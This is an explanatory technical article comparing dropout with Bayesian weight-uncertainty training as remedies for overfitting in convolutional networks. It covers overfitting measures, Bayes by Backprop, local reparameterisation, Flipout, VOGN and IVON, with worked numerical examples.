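# Weight-Uncertainty Training and Dropout as Remedies for Overfitting in Deep Convolutional Networks

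## What are overfitting, dropout and weight uncertainty?

Overfitting is a common fault in which a statistical model learns quirks of its training data that do not recur elsewhere, making its predictions on new data worse. Large neural networks are prone to it because they have enough adjustable numbers, called weights, to memorise individual examples. Dropout, a widely used remedy dating from 2012, switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. Weight-uncertainty training, a remedy from Bayesian statistics, learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Papers from 2015 to 2019 reported that it curbs overfitting about as well as dropout does. Whether they were right depends partly on how one measures overfitting, because the usual measures can give conflicting results.

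### Convolutional networks and their test data

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the labels of the training examples.

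Convolutional networks are neural networks designed for images. Their early layers slide small grids of weights across the picture, so each grid responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. Pooling layers then shrink the result, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Repeated convolution, nonlinearity and pooling build a hierarchy of visual features. *Empirical Ablation and Ensemble Optimization of a Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) credits this hierarchy for much of these networks' dominance in image classification. The last layers turn the features into a probability for each class.

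Three data sets supply most of the evidence on overfitting in these networks. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same image size and split but 100 classes, so it has only 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. ImageNet has over 15 million labelled photographs, but researchers mostly use the subset from its annual recognition challenge, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) list these images at 256 by 256 pixels in *Dropout*. Researchers still use CIFAR-10 in 2026 because experiments on it take little compute and it remains hard enough to separate good methods from poor ones.

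### Measuring overfitting

With limited training data, some of the patterns a network can find occur in the training images only by chance and are absent from new images, even those from the same source. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016) accordingly defines overfitting by its symptom, which is that training loss goes down while test loss goes up.

To detect overfitting, researchers hold some images out of training, usually in a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final score. For example, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) divided each CIFAR set into 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

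The most direct measure is the train–test gap, which is accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on held-out images. *Dynamic Dropout* (2025), a recent experiment on CIFAR-10, treats a large difference of this kind as the mark of overfitting. But the gap can mislead badly when it stands alone. Take three networks, invented for illustration:

| Network | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Train–test gap |
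|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 70% | 29 points |
| B | 72% | 70% | 2 points |
| C | 95% | 76% | 19 points |

B has by far the smallest train–test gap, but it classifies new images no better than A does. Its gap is small because it fits the training images poorly, and a technique that only made training worse could produce the same result. C is the best choice even though its gap is more than nine times B's, because it classifies six more of every hundred new images correctly. A reported fall in the train–test gap therefore means little without the held-out accuracy.

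Held-out accuracy has a blind spot of its own: it ignores how confident the network was. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes this into account. For $n$ held-out images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, its average is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gave to the true label. Lower is better. Suppose two networks both classify 70% of new images correctly. One gives the true class a probability of 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.01 whenever it is wrong; the other gives 0.8 and 0.2. The first has an NLL of 1.39 and the second 0.64, and nearly all of the first network's score comes from its confident errors.

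The two measures can move in opposite directions during a single training run. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and cut the size of the training steps after 250 passes through the data. The NLL on test images then got worse, a sign of overfitting, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

A related score, the expected calibration error (ECE), isolates the match between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To compute the ECE, one sorts the held-out predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages these differences in proportion to the number of predictions in each bin:

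$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

*Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) notes that ECE has a weakness because it depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall. NLL needs no bins, but it measures calibration and classification error together. A low ECE also doesn't prove that a classifier is good. A network that gave every CIFAR-10 class a probability of 10% would have an ECE of zero but be right only a tenth of the time.

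Temperature scaling can also improve calibration after training, with little computation. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on the validation set, before converting them to probabilities. This keeps the ranking of the classes, and therefore the accuracy, the same. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling as a baseline, partly because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends between models. Similarly, when a Bayesian method has a lower ECE than a dropout network without temperature scaling, temperature scaling alone might have improved the dropout network's ECE as much.

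### How dropout works

Srivastava and colleagues trace much of overfitting to what they call co-adaptation. Units learn to correct one another's mistakes, and the resulting arrangements work on the training data but break down on new data. Dropout makes the presence of any particular unit unreliable, so each has to be useful in many different company. For every training image, the algorithm does the following:

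1. It draws a random mask, with one number per unit. The number is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.
2. It multiplies each unit's output by its mask number, which silences the units that drew a zero and leaves a "thinned" network.
3. It computes the loss on the thinned network and sends the corrections back through the surviving units only.
4. It averages the corrections over a small batch of images, each with its own mask, and updates the shared weights.

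At prediction time all units are present, and without an adjustment the next layer would receive larger inputs than it did in training. The original remedy is to multiply each unit's outgoing weights by $p$. If a unit outputs 2, its outgoing weight is 3 and $p$ is 0.5, then its contribution in training was 6 half the time and 0 the other half, or 3 on average; at prediction time the halved weight of 1.5 gives 3 every time. An equivalent convention divides the surviving outputs by $p$ during training and leaves the weights alone afterwards. (Some papers quote the probability of dropping a unit, $1-p$, so a rate of 0.2 can mean mild dropout or severe dropout.)

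A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible thinned versions, all sharing one set of weights, and the rescaled full network approximates their average with little computation. Srivastava and colleagues found $p = 0.5$ close to optimal for hidden units on a wide range of tasks. In their CIFAR networks, $p$ decreased from 0.9 at the input to 0.5 in the last layers. Training with dropout typically takes two to three times as long as training the same network without it, because each update comes from a different random architecture and is noisy.

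The single full network only approximates the average of the many thinned networks, because averaging the outputs of nonlinear networks does not generally give the output of one averaged network. Monte Carlo dropout estimates the average more directly. It leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the same image through the network $T$ times with a new random mask each time, and averages the $T$ sets of probabilities. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) gave this procedure a Bayesian justification and used the spread among the passes to measure the network's uncertainty. The procedure may do little for accuracy. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues needed about 50 passes to match the single full network, and further passes improved on it by well under one standard deviation.

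### Other regularisers in the same experiments

Any technique intended to improve predictions on new data counts as a regulariser, and few networks train with only one. Four others turn up constantly alongside dropout and weight uncertainty:

- Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls them towards zero.
- Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as rotated ones, under the same labels.
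- Early stopping ends training once the error on held-out images no longer improves.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and spread over the current batch of images. Its main purpose is faster and steadier training, but it often improves generalisation as well.

Data augmentation can easily affect test error more than the method being studied. Krizhevsky reports a test error on CIFAR-10 of 18% for a baseline convolutional network without augmentation and 11% with it. That seven-point gain is more than double the gain Srivastava and colleagues got from dropout on the same data, though with different networks. A comparison that augments the data for only one method therefore mostly measures the effect of augmentation.

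Regularisers can also affect accuracy and calibration differently. When Guo and colleagues added batch normalisation to a six-layer convolutional network, accuracy rose slightly but calibration got worse. When they increased weight decay, calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) describes "double descent", in which the test error of a sufficiently large network falls, rises, and then falls again if training continues long enough. A researcher who uses early stopping and halts at the first rise may therefore record overfitting that further training would have undone.

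Opperman and colleagues also ran their own comparison on CIFAR-10. The mean F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.740 without regularisation to 0.477 with dropout, over 15 runs each. The choice of settings may account for part of this drop. They tuned the dropout rates separately from shared settings such as layer width and learning rate (the size of the training steps), whereas Srivastava and colleagues advise wider layers and a learning rate 10 to 100 times higher for dropout. Dropout is evidently not a fixed standard for judging other methods, because its performance depends on how well the network around it is tuned.

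### From single weights to distributions

Ordinary training, here called frequentist, ends with one value for each weight. Many other values would usually have fitted the training images about as well, and the networks they define may disagree about a new image. Bayesian training keeps these alternatives in play. It begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that expresses which weights $w$ are plausible before any data are available. Given training data $D$, Bayes' rule converts the prior into a posterior:

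$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

The term $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels. Weights therefore score highly in the posterior if they fit the data and were reasonably plausible to begin with. To predict the label $y$ of a new image $x$, the Bayesian method averages over all possible networks, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

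$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

The averaged prediction is confident when the plausible networks agree and spreads its probability over several classes when they disagree. This helps lower NLL by making confident errors less likely.

Frequentist training can also involve a prior. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) explains that training with weight decay amounts to choosing the single most probable set of weights given the data and a Gaussian prior. Bayesian training estimates the whole distribution over weights instead of only its most probable point.

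That distribution cannot be computed exactly for a large network, because the denominator of Bayes' rule, $p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$, integrates over every possible setting of the weights. Gal notes that the integral has an exact solution for simple models such as Bayesian linear regression, where the prior and the likelihood have matching forms. With a network's stacked nonlinear layers, the forms no longer match. Trying every combination of weights is also infeasible, since just ten values for each of a million weights would give $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations.

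Weight-uncertainty training approximates the posterior distribution over the weights, usually by giving each weight its own Gaussian and adjusting the mean and standard deviation during training. Bayes by Backprop, a 2015 algorithm, does this by ordinary gradient descent. To make a prediction, the method draws several networks from the learned distribution and averages their outputs. This step is called posterior averaging and closely resembles Monte Carlo dropout. In practice, standard dropout uses a rate chosen in advance, while weight-uncertainty training learns how much noise to apply to each weight. Crude weight noise can severely harm performance. When Opperman and colleagues added small random values to all weights at intervals during training, their F1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.740 to 0.033.

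Srivastava and colleagues considered Bayesian averaging more correct in principle, because dropout counts every thinned network equally, however well it fits the data. They compared the two on a small genetics data set with 2,932 training cases, using a score in bits where higher is better. A standard network with early stopping scored 440, a dropout network 567 and a Bayesian network 623. However, the Bayesian network had only a few tens of units, and they considered such networks slow to train and difficult to scale up. The result shows that averaging over weights can help when data are scarce, but it is weak evidence about convolutional networks with millions of weights, which must use rougher approximations.

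### What "as effective as dropout" could mean

An equal train–test gap is the easiest standard to meet, but it guarantees little, as network B shows. Equal held-out accuracy is a better standard and is close to the original claim, since "comparable performance to dropout" in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* refers to test error on MNIST. Equal NLL requires good probabilities as well as correct labels. A Bayesian method should have an advantage on this measure, so a tie would be disappointing.

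Comparing the two methods with equal computation puts weight uncertainty at a considerable disadvantage. Bayes by Backprop doubles the number of parameters, and Blundell et al. (2015) estimated that each training iteration takes about twice as long as a dropout iteration. Gal and Ghahramani objected that the method required a prohibitive amount of computation and only matched existing techniques. Prediction also takes more computation, since averaging ten sampled networks requires ten passes, while standard dropout needs one. With the same amount of computation, a dropout user could train a larger network, or train several and average them.

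## How is a convolutional network trained with uncertain weights?

Because the exact posterior is intractable, variational methods approximate it with a distribution from a simple family. The usual choice is the mean-field Gaussian family, in which each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Training adjusts these means and standard deviations, written together as $\theta$, to make the approximation $q_\theta(w)$ as close to the posterior as the family allows.

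### The training objective

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the log ratio of two densities over samples from the first of them:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\bigl[\log q_\theta(w) - \log p(w\mid D)\bigr].$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It contains the very posterior that nobody can compute, but Bayes' rule offers a way round this, because $\log p(w\mid D) = \log p(D\mid w) + \log p(w) - \log p(D)$. Substituting this gives

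$$\mathrm{KL}[q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[-\log p(D\mid w)] + \mathrm{KL}[q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w)] + \log p(D).$$

The troublesome term $\log p(D)$ is now a constant. It doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it has no influence on which distribution is best, and training can ignore it. What remains is the variational objective:

$$F(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[-\log p(D\mid w)]}_{\text{expected data loss}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w)]}_{\text{KL penalty}}.$$

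The expected data loss is the ordinary training loss, summed over all training images and averaged over networks drawn from $q_\theta$. The KL penalty measures how much the learned distribution differs from the prior. Many papers maximise $-F$ instead and call it the evidence lower bound, because it never exceeds $\log p(D)$.

Minimising the data loss alone would shrink every $\sigma$ towards zero and turn the method into frequentist training, while minimising the KL penalty alone would return the weights to the prior, so the network would learn nothing. Minimising both together gives a network that still works when noise disturbs its weights, with as much noise on each weight as the data permit.

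The divergence is averaged over samples from $q_\theta$ rather than from the posterior, so the objective heavily penalises a distribution that puts probability where the posterior has almost none. It has no comparable penalty for missing a region where the posterior is high. A neural network usually has many separate sets of weights that fit the data well, so a mean-field Gaussian tends to centre on one of them and describe the uncertainty around it.

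### The objective as the length of a message

This objective predates the modern algorithms and first appeared as a data compression problem. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) describes a sender who knows both the inputs and the correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then sends its weights and corrections for its errors. A network that memorises the data needs few corrections but very precise weights, so the whole message may be no shorter than the outputs themselves.

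Hinton and van Camp showed why a noisy weight takes fewer bits to send than a precise one, even though it has a variance as well as a mean. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one exact value $w$ from the learned distribution $q$, and sends it with a code based on the prior $p$. The coded message has length $-\log p(w)$ plus a constant for the precision. Once the receiver has reconstructed the correct outputs, he can run the same training algorithm, recover $q$, and work out which random bits the sender used. Because the receiver gets those bits too, their length, $-\log q(w)$ plus the same constant, is subtracted from the length of the message. The average net length is the average of $\log q(w) - \log p(w)$, which is the KL penalty.

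In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves used this reading to check for overfitting. If the weights and corrections together take much less space than the labels alone, the network has probably found real patterns. Graves tested the idea on a recurrent speech network with 139,536 weights. With a learned Gaussian for each weight, the network compressed the training labels to 28.6% of their length under a uniform code. Its phoneme error rate was 23.8% without needing early stopping, against 27.1% for frequentist training with early stopping. The test covered only one network and one speech data set, but it showed that the objective could work as a regulariser outside very small models.

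### The cost of a single weight

For a mean-field Gaussian and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the KL penalty is a sum of separate costs, one for each weight:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Take a weight with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, and a prior with $s = 0.1$. The logarithm is $\ln 2 = 0.693$, the fraction is $0.0125/0.02 = 0.625$, and the total is $0.693 + 0.625 - 0.5 = 0.818$. The weight costs about 0.82 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, or 1.18 bits. Changing the mean or the standard deviation alters the cost as follows:

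| Change | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean moves to zero | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Noise rises to the prior's width | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Noise falls to a fifth | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| Noise rises to twice the prior's width | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.31 |

The part of the penalty that depends on the mean, $\mu^2/2s^2$, is ordinary weight decay. The part that depends on $\sigma$ is new, and it is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the prior's standard deviation, $s$. Once $\sigma$ is far below $s$, each further halving adds almost exactly one bit to the penalty. A weight that does nothing for the predictions will drift to $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = s$, where its penalty is zero. An important weight has to reduce the data loss by more than the penalty it adds.

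Graves used the same contrast to decide which weights to delete. His rule removes a weight when the ratio $|\mu|/\sigma$ is small, and he suggested 0.83 as a safe upper limit. The weight in the example has a ratio of 2, so it would stay.

### Sharing the KL penalty among minibatches

Training updates the parameters after each minibatch, a small random portion of the training images. The data loss divides naturally among minibatches because each image contributes its own term. The KL penalty depends on the weights and not on any image, so its share in each update must be chosen. Graves gave each of $M$ minibatches a share of $1/M$. If the penalty is seen as the length of a message describing the weights, the sender transmits that message only once for the whole data set, so one pass through the data should count the penalty once.

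CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 100 images has $M = 500$, so each update counts 0.2% of the penalty. It is easy to scale the penalty incorrectly because most software averages the loss over the images in a minibatch instead of summing it. With an averaged loss, the right divisor for the penalty is the number of training images, 50,000. Dividing by 500 instead makes the prior a hundred times too strong, and the network will probably underfit.

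The minibatches don't need equal shares of the penalty, as long as the shares add up to one. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* reports that an uneven scheme worked well. Minibatch $i$ of $M$ gets the share $2^{M-i}/(2^M-1)$, so the first minibatch of each pass gets about half of the penalty, the next a quarter, and so on. With 500 minibatches, the first ten get 99.9% of the penalty, and the updates from the remaining 490 depend almost entirely on the data. According to the paper, this is most useful early in training, before the data have had much effect on the weights.

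### One step of Bayes by Backprop

Minimising $F$ by gradient descent is difficult because the data loss is an average over random weights, and the distribution of those weights depends on the parameters being trained. Bayes by Backprop separates the randomness from the parameters by drawing a noise value $\varepsilon$ from a fixed standard Gaussian and computing the weight as $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ held fixed, $w$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the chain rule applies. The resulting gradient is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over the noise, whereas Graves's earlier gradient for the variance was an approximation.

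The algorithm also has to keep $\sigma$ positive. It does so by storing an unrestricted number $\rho$ and setting $\sigma = \log(1+\exp(\rho))$, which is positive for every $\rho$. With a Gaussian prior, one step goes like this:

1. Draw a separate $\varepsilon$ for every weight.
2. Compute $\sigma = \log(1+\exp(\rho))$ and $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$.
3. Run the minibatch through the network with the weights $w$ and compute the data loss.
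4. Use backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network, to find the slope $g$ of the data loss with respect to each $w$.
5. Update the two stored numbers with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\left(g + \frac{1}{M}\frac{\mu}{s^2}\right),$$

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho - \alpha\left(g\,\varepsilon + \frac{1}{M}\Bigl(\frac{\sigma}{s^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma}\Bigr)\right)\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\rho)}.$$

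The slope $g$ appears in both updates, and it is the same quantity that frequentist training computes. One backward pass therefore serves both parameters.

The weight from the last example has $\sigma = 0.05$, which corresponds to $\rho = -2.97$. Suppose that $M = 500$ and the draw is $\varepsilon = 1.2$, so that $w = 0.16$, and that the data loss, summed over the minibatch, has a slope of 0.5 there. The gradient for $\mu$ is 0.5 from the data plus $10/500 = 0.02$ from the penalty, or 0.52. The gradient for $\sigma$ is $0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$ from the data plus $-15/500 = -0.03$ from the penalty, or 0.57. Multiplying by the last factor in the update, 0.049, gives a gradient of 0.028 for $\rho$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the mean falls from 0.1 to 0.0948, but the standard deviation falls only from 0.05 to 0.04999. Under plain gradient descent, a badly chosen starting value for $\sigma$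 can therefore persist for many thousands of steps.

The algorithm uses the product $g\varepsilon$ to determine how much noise a weight can tolerate. If the mean lies at the bottom of a valley in the loss, $g$ and $\varepsilon$ are both positive when noise moves the weight to the right and both negative when it moves the weight to the left. Their product is positive in both cases, so the update reduces $\sigma$. A steeper valley gives a larger product and less noise. Where the loss is flat, $g$ is near zero, and the KL penalty widens the distribution towards the prior.

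*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* estimated the KL penalty from the same random draw, as $\log q_\theta(w) - \log p(w)$, instead of using the exact formula. The estimate performed no better or worse where both were available, but it also works with priors that have no exact formula, including the paper's preferred prior, a mixture of two Gaussians. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory textbook, still presents the algorithm, with a mixture prior whose default standard deviations are 0.1 and 1.5.

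### Why shared noise slows training

As described so far, all images in a minibatch pass through the same randomly drawn network. If the draw happens to be a bad one, it distorts the gradient for every image in the same direction, and averaging over the images does little to help. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, made this precise. If $L_i$ is the loss on image $i$ and the minibatch has $B$ images, the variance of the average loss is

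$$\frac{1}{B}\mathrm{Var}[L_i] + \frac{B-1}{B}\mathrm{Cov}[L_i, L_j].$$

A larger minibatch shrinks the variance term but leaves the covariance term almost unchanged. Suppose the variance term is 1 for a single image and the covariance is 0.01. The total variance is 0.020 with 100 images and 0.011 with 1,000, so ten times the computation reduces it by less than half.

Drawing new weights for every image would remove the covariance, but it would take too much computation to be practical. Kingma and colleagues considered a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights and would need a million random numbers per image. Using separate weights for each image would also replace one large matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast, with many small ones.

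### Sampling outputs instead of weights

Their solution, local reparameterisation, uses the fact that a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian. If a unit receives inputs $a_i$ through weights with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, its output before the nonlinearity has

$$\text{mean } \gamma = \sum_i a_i\mu_i, \qquad \text{variance } \delta_b = \sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2.$$

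One can therefore draw the output directly, without drawing the weights, as $b = \gamma + \sqrt{\delta_b}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each image and unit. For example, if the inputs are 1 and 2 and their weights have means 0.1 and 0.3 and standard deviations 0.05 and 0.1, the output has a mean of $0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$ and a variance of $0.0025 + 0.04 = 0.0425$, so $b = 0.7 + 0.206\,\zeta$. The large layer now needs a thousand random numbers per image instead of a million.

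Gradient noise falls for two reasons. Each image has independent noise, so the covariance vanishes. The effect of the noise is also easier to identify, because a single $\zeta$ determines the disturbance to an output, whereas a thousand separate $\varepsilon$ values would each have contributed a little.

Kingma and colleagues measured gradient variance and training time on a fully connected network for MNIST digits, with minibatches of 1,000. After ten passes through the data, the gradient variance in the top layer was 49,000 with shared weights, 14,000 with separate weights for each image, and 7,800 with local reparameterisation. One pass took 7.4 seconds with local reparameterisation and 1,635 seconds with separate weights. After 100 passes, the variance with local reparameterisation was still 1,200, about twenty times that of the same network without weight noise.

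The convolutional version replaces the two sums with two convolutions. Shridhar, Laumann and Liwicki (2018), in *A Comprehensive guide to Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Variational Inference*, wrote the output of a layer with input $A$ as

$$b = A * \mu + \varepsilon \odot \sqrt{A^2 * (\alpha \odot \mu^2)},$$

where $*$ is convolution and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. One convolution applies the mean filters to the input and gives the mean output. The other applies the variances to the squared input and gives the variance of the output. The layer then adds noise of the right size to each output value. Shridhar and colleagues expressed the variance of each weight as $\alpha\mu^2$, so the second set of parameters, $\alpha$, describes the noise in proportion to the weight's own size. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the learning rate.)

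A convolutional layer, however, uses the same filter at every position in the image, so a random change to the filter should affect all positions together. If an image contains two identical patches of sky, any single filter drawn from the distribution gives the same output for both. Local reparameterisation draws separate noise for each output, so the two outputs differ. Each has the correct mean and variance, but the correlation between them is lost.

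For this reason, *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) treats the method as exact only for fully connected layers without shared weights, and omits it from the convolutional comparison because its gradient would be biased. The convolutional networks of Shridhar and colleagues therefore did not minimise exactly the intended objective. They were trained with noise on the outputs that resembles weight noise. This noise could still be a good regulariser, but its success or failure is only indirect evidence about a true distribution over filters.

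### Flipout

Flipout reduces the covariance without this bias. It draws one set of random disturbances $\Delta W$ for the minibatch, as plain Bayes by Backprop does, then flips their signs in a different random pattern for each image. If a weight's disturbance is $+0.03$ for one image, it may be $-0.03$ for the next. Because a Gaussian centred on zero is symmetric, the flipped disturbances follow the same distribution as the originals. The gradient therefore stays correct on average.

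A separate random sign for every weight and image would again be too expensive. Wen and colleagues instead draw a vector of signs $s$ for the inputs of the layer and another, $r$, for its outputs, and multiply each disturbance by the two signs that belong to it. For an input $x$ and mean weights $\overline{W}$, the layer then computes

$$\overline{W}^{\top}x + \bigl(\Delta W^{\top}(x\odot s)\bigr)\odot r.$$

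It flips the signs of the inputs, applies the disturbances, flips the signs of the results and adds them to the undisturbed output. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of one, so an update takes roughly twice as much computation. In a convolutional layer, one sign per channel is enough. Each filter then stays the same across any one image, so the two patches of sky give the same output again.

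Sign flips don't remove all of the covariance, because the whole minibatch still shares the same disturbance sizes. The remainder was negligible in tests with up to about 8,200 images per minibatch, including tests of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gradient variance kept falling in inverse proportion to minibatch size, whereas with shared noise it levelled off between 100 and 1,000 images. Wen and colleagues also trained two networks on MNIST by Bayes by Backprop with minibatches of 8,192. Flipout needed about a third as many updates as shared noise, which made training 1.5 times as fast after allowing for the extra computation. At the minibatch sizes of around 100 that are common on CIFAR, the covariance matters much less, and flipout may not be worth the extra computation.

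### Setting the noise from the curvature

Even with less noisy gradients, Bayes by Backprop was not competitive on large networks. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) attributed this to applying standard gradient methods directly to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which usually converged very slowly. The problem is that equal steps in these parameters can change the distribution by very different amounts. Moving the mean by 0.01 hardly changes a Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, but moves one with $\sigma = 0.001$ by ten standard deviations. A natural gradient corrects for this by measuring each step by how much it changes the distribution.

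For Gaussians the correction leads to a simple rule. Graves had already used the fact that the expected data loss changes with $\sigma$ at a rate of $\sigma C$, where $C$ is the average curvature of the summed loss along that weight. The KL penalty changes at the rate $\sigma/s^2 - 1/\sigma$. At the best value of $\sigma$ the two rates cancel, which gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = C + \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

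The curvature of the loss and the prior determine the right amount of noise for each weight. A weight gets little noise where the loss curves sharply, and noise as wide as the prior where the loss is flat. Natural-gradient methods keep a running estimate of the curvature and compute $\sigma$ from it, so they don't need $\rho$.

Osawa and colleagues used a method called Variational Online Gauss–Newton (VOGN). Let $h$ be the estimated curvature of the average loss per image, $N$ the number of training images and $\delta$ the strength of the prior divided by $N$. For each minibatch, VOGN draws weights $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, computes the gradient $g_i$ for every image separately, and makes the updates

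$$h \leftarrow (1-\beta)h + \beta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_i g_i^2, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\,\frac{\bar g + \delta\mu}{h+\delta}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N(h+\delta)},$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient and $\beta$ sets how fast old estimates fade.

VOGN's update closely resembles that of Adam, a widely used frequentist optimiser that also divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. The main difference is that Adam averages the gradients over the minibatch and then squares the result, while VOGN squares each image's gradient before averaging. If two images have gradients of $+3$ and $-3$, Adam's version gives 0 and VOGN's gives 9. VOGN's squared gradients approximate the curvature, and Graves noted that the approximation improves as the network fits the data better. VOGN is slower than Adam because it needs a separate gradient for every image, and standard software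 computes only the average.

Osawa and colleagues made several adjustments to get VOGN to work on large networks, and some of them affect how closely the result follows Bayes' rule. They added a damping constant to $h+\delta$, which makes the noise narrower than the formula prescribes. They also started with a weaker KL penalty, for instance a tenth of its full strength, and raised it during training. To allow for data augmentation, they multiplied $N$ by ten on CIFAR-10, counting five crops of each image, each with and without mirroring. Where curvature dominates, this cuts $\sigma$ by a factor of about three. They acknowledged that changing $N$ in this way needed more theoretical study. Ten altered copies of one photograph carry less information than ten photographs, so the learned distribution is probably narrower than Bayes' rule would justify.

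### IVON line by line

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced a successor called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), which needs no gradients for individual images and runs at nearly the cost of Adam. Its objective is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\bar\ell(w)] + \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)],$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per image. With $\lambda = N$ this is the same as $F$. The means start as ordinary random network weights, and $h$ starts at a constant that the user chooses. Each step then consists of seven lines:

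1. $\hat g \leftarrow \nabla\bar\ell(w)$, with $w = \mu+\sigma\varepsilon$. Draw one set of weights and compute the ordinary minibatch gradient there.
2. $\hat h \leftarrow \hat g\,(w-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Estimate the curvature from the gradient and the noise.
3. $g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat g$. Update a running average of the gradients.
4. $h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat h + \tfrac12(1-\beta_2)^2(h-\hat h)^2/(h+\delta)$. Update a running average of the curvature, with a correction.
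5. $\bar g \leftarrow g/(1-\beta_1^t)$. At step $t$, compensate for the fact that the average in line 3 started from zero.
6. $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha(\bar g+\delta\mu)/(h+\delta)$. Move the mean, with shorter steps where the curvature is high.
7. $\sigma \leftarrow 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$. Compute the new standard deviation.

The curvature estimate in line 2 replaces VOGN's squared gradients. Since $w-\mu = \sigma\varepsilon$, the estimate equals $\hat g\varepsilon/\sigma$. Bayes by Backprop uses the same product of slope and noise, $\hat g\varepsilon$, to adjust $\rho$. In a valley with curvature $c$ and its lowest point at $\mu$, the slope at $w$ is $c\sigma\varepsilon$, so the estimate is $c\varepsilon^2$. Because the average of $\varepsilon^2$ is one, the estimate is correct on average.

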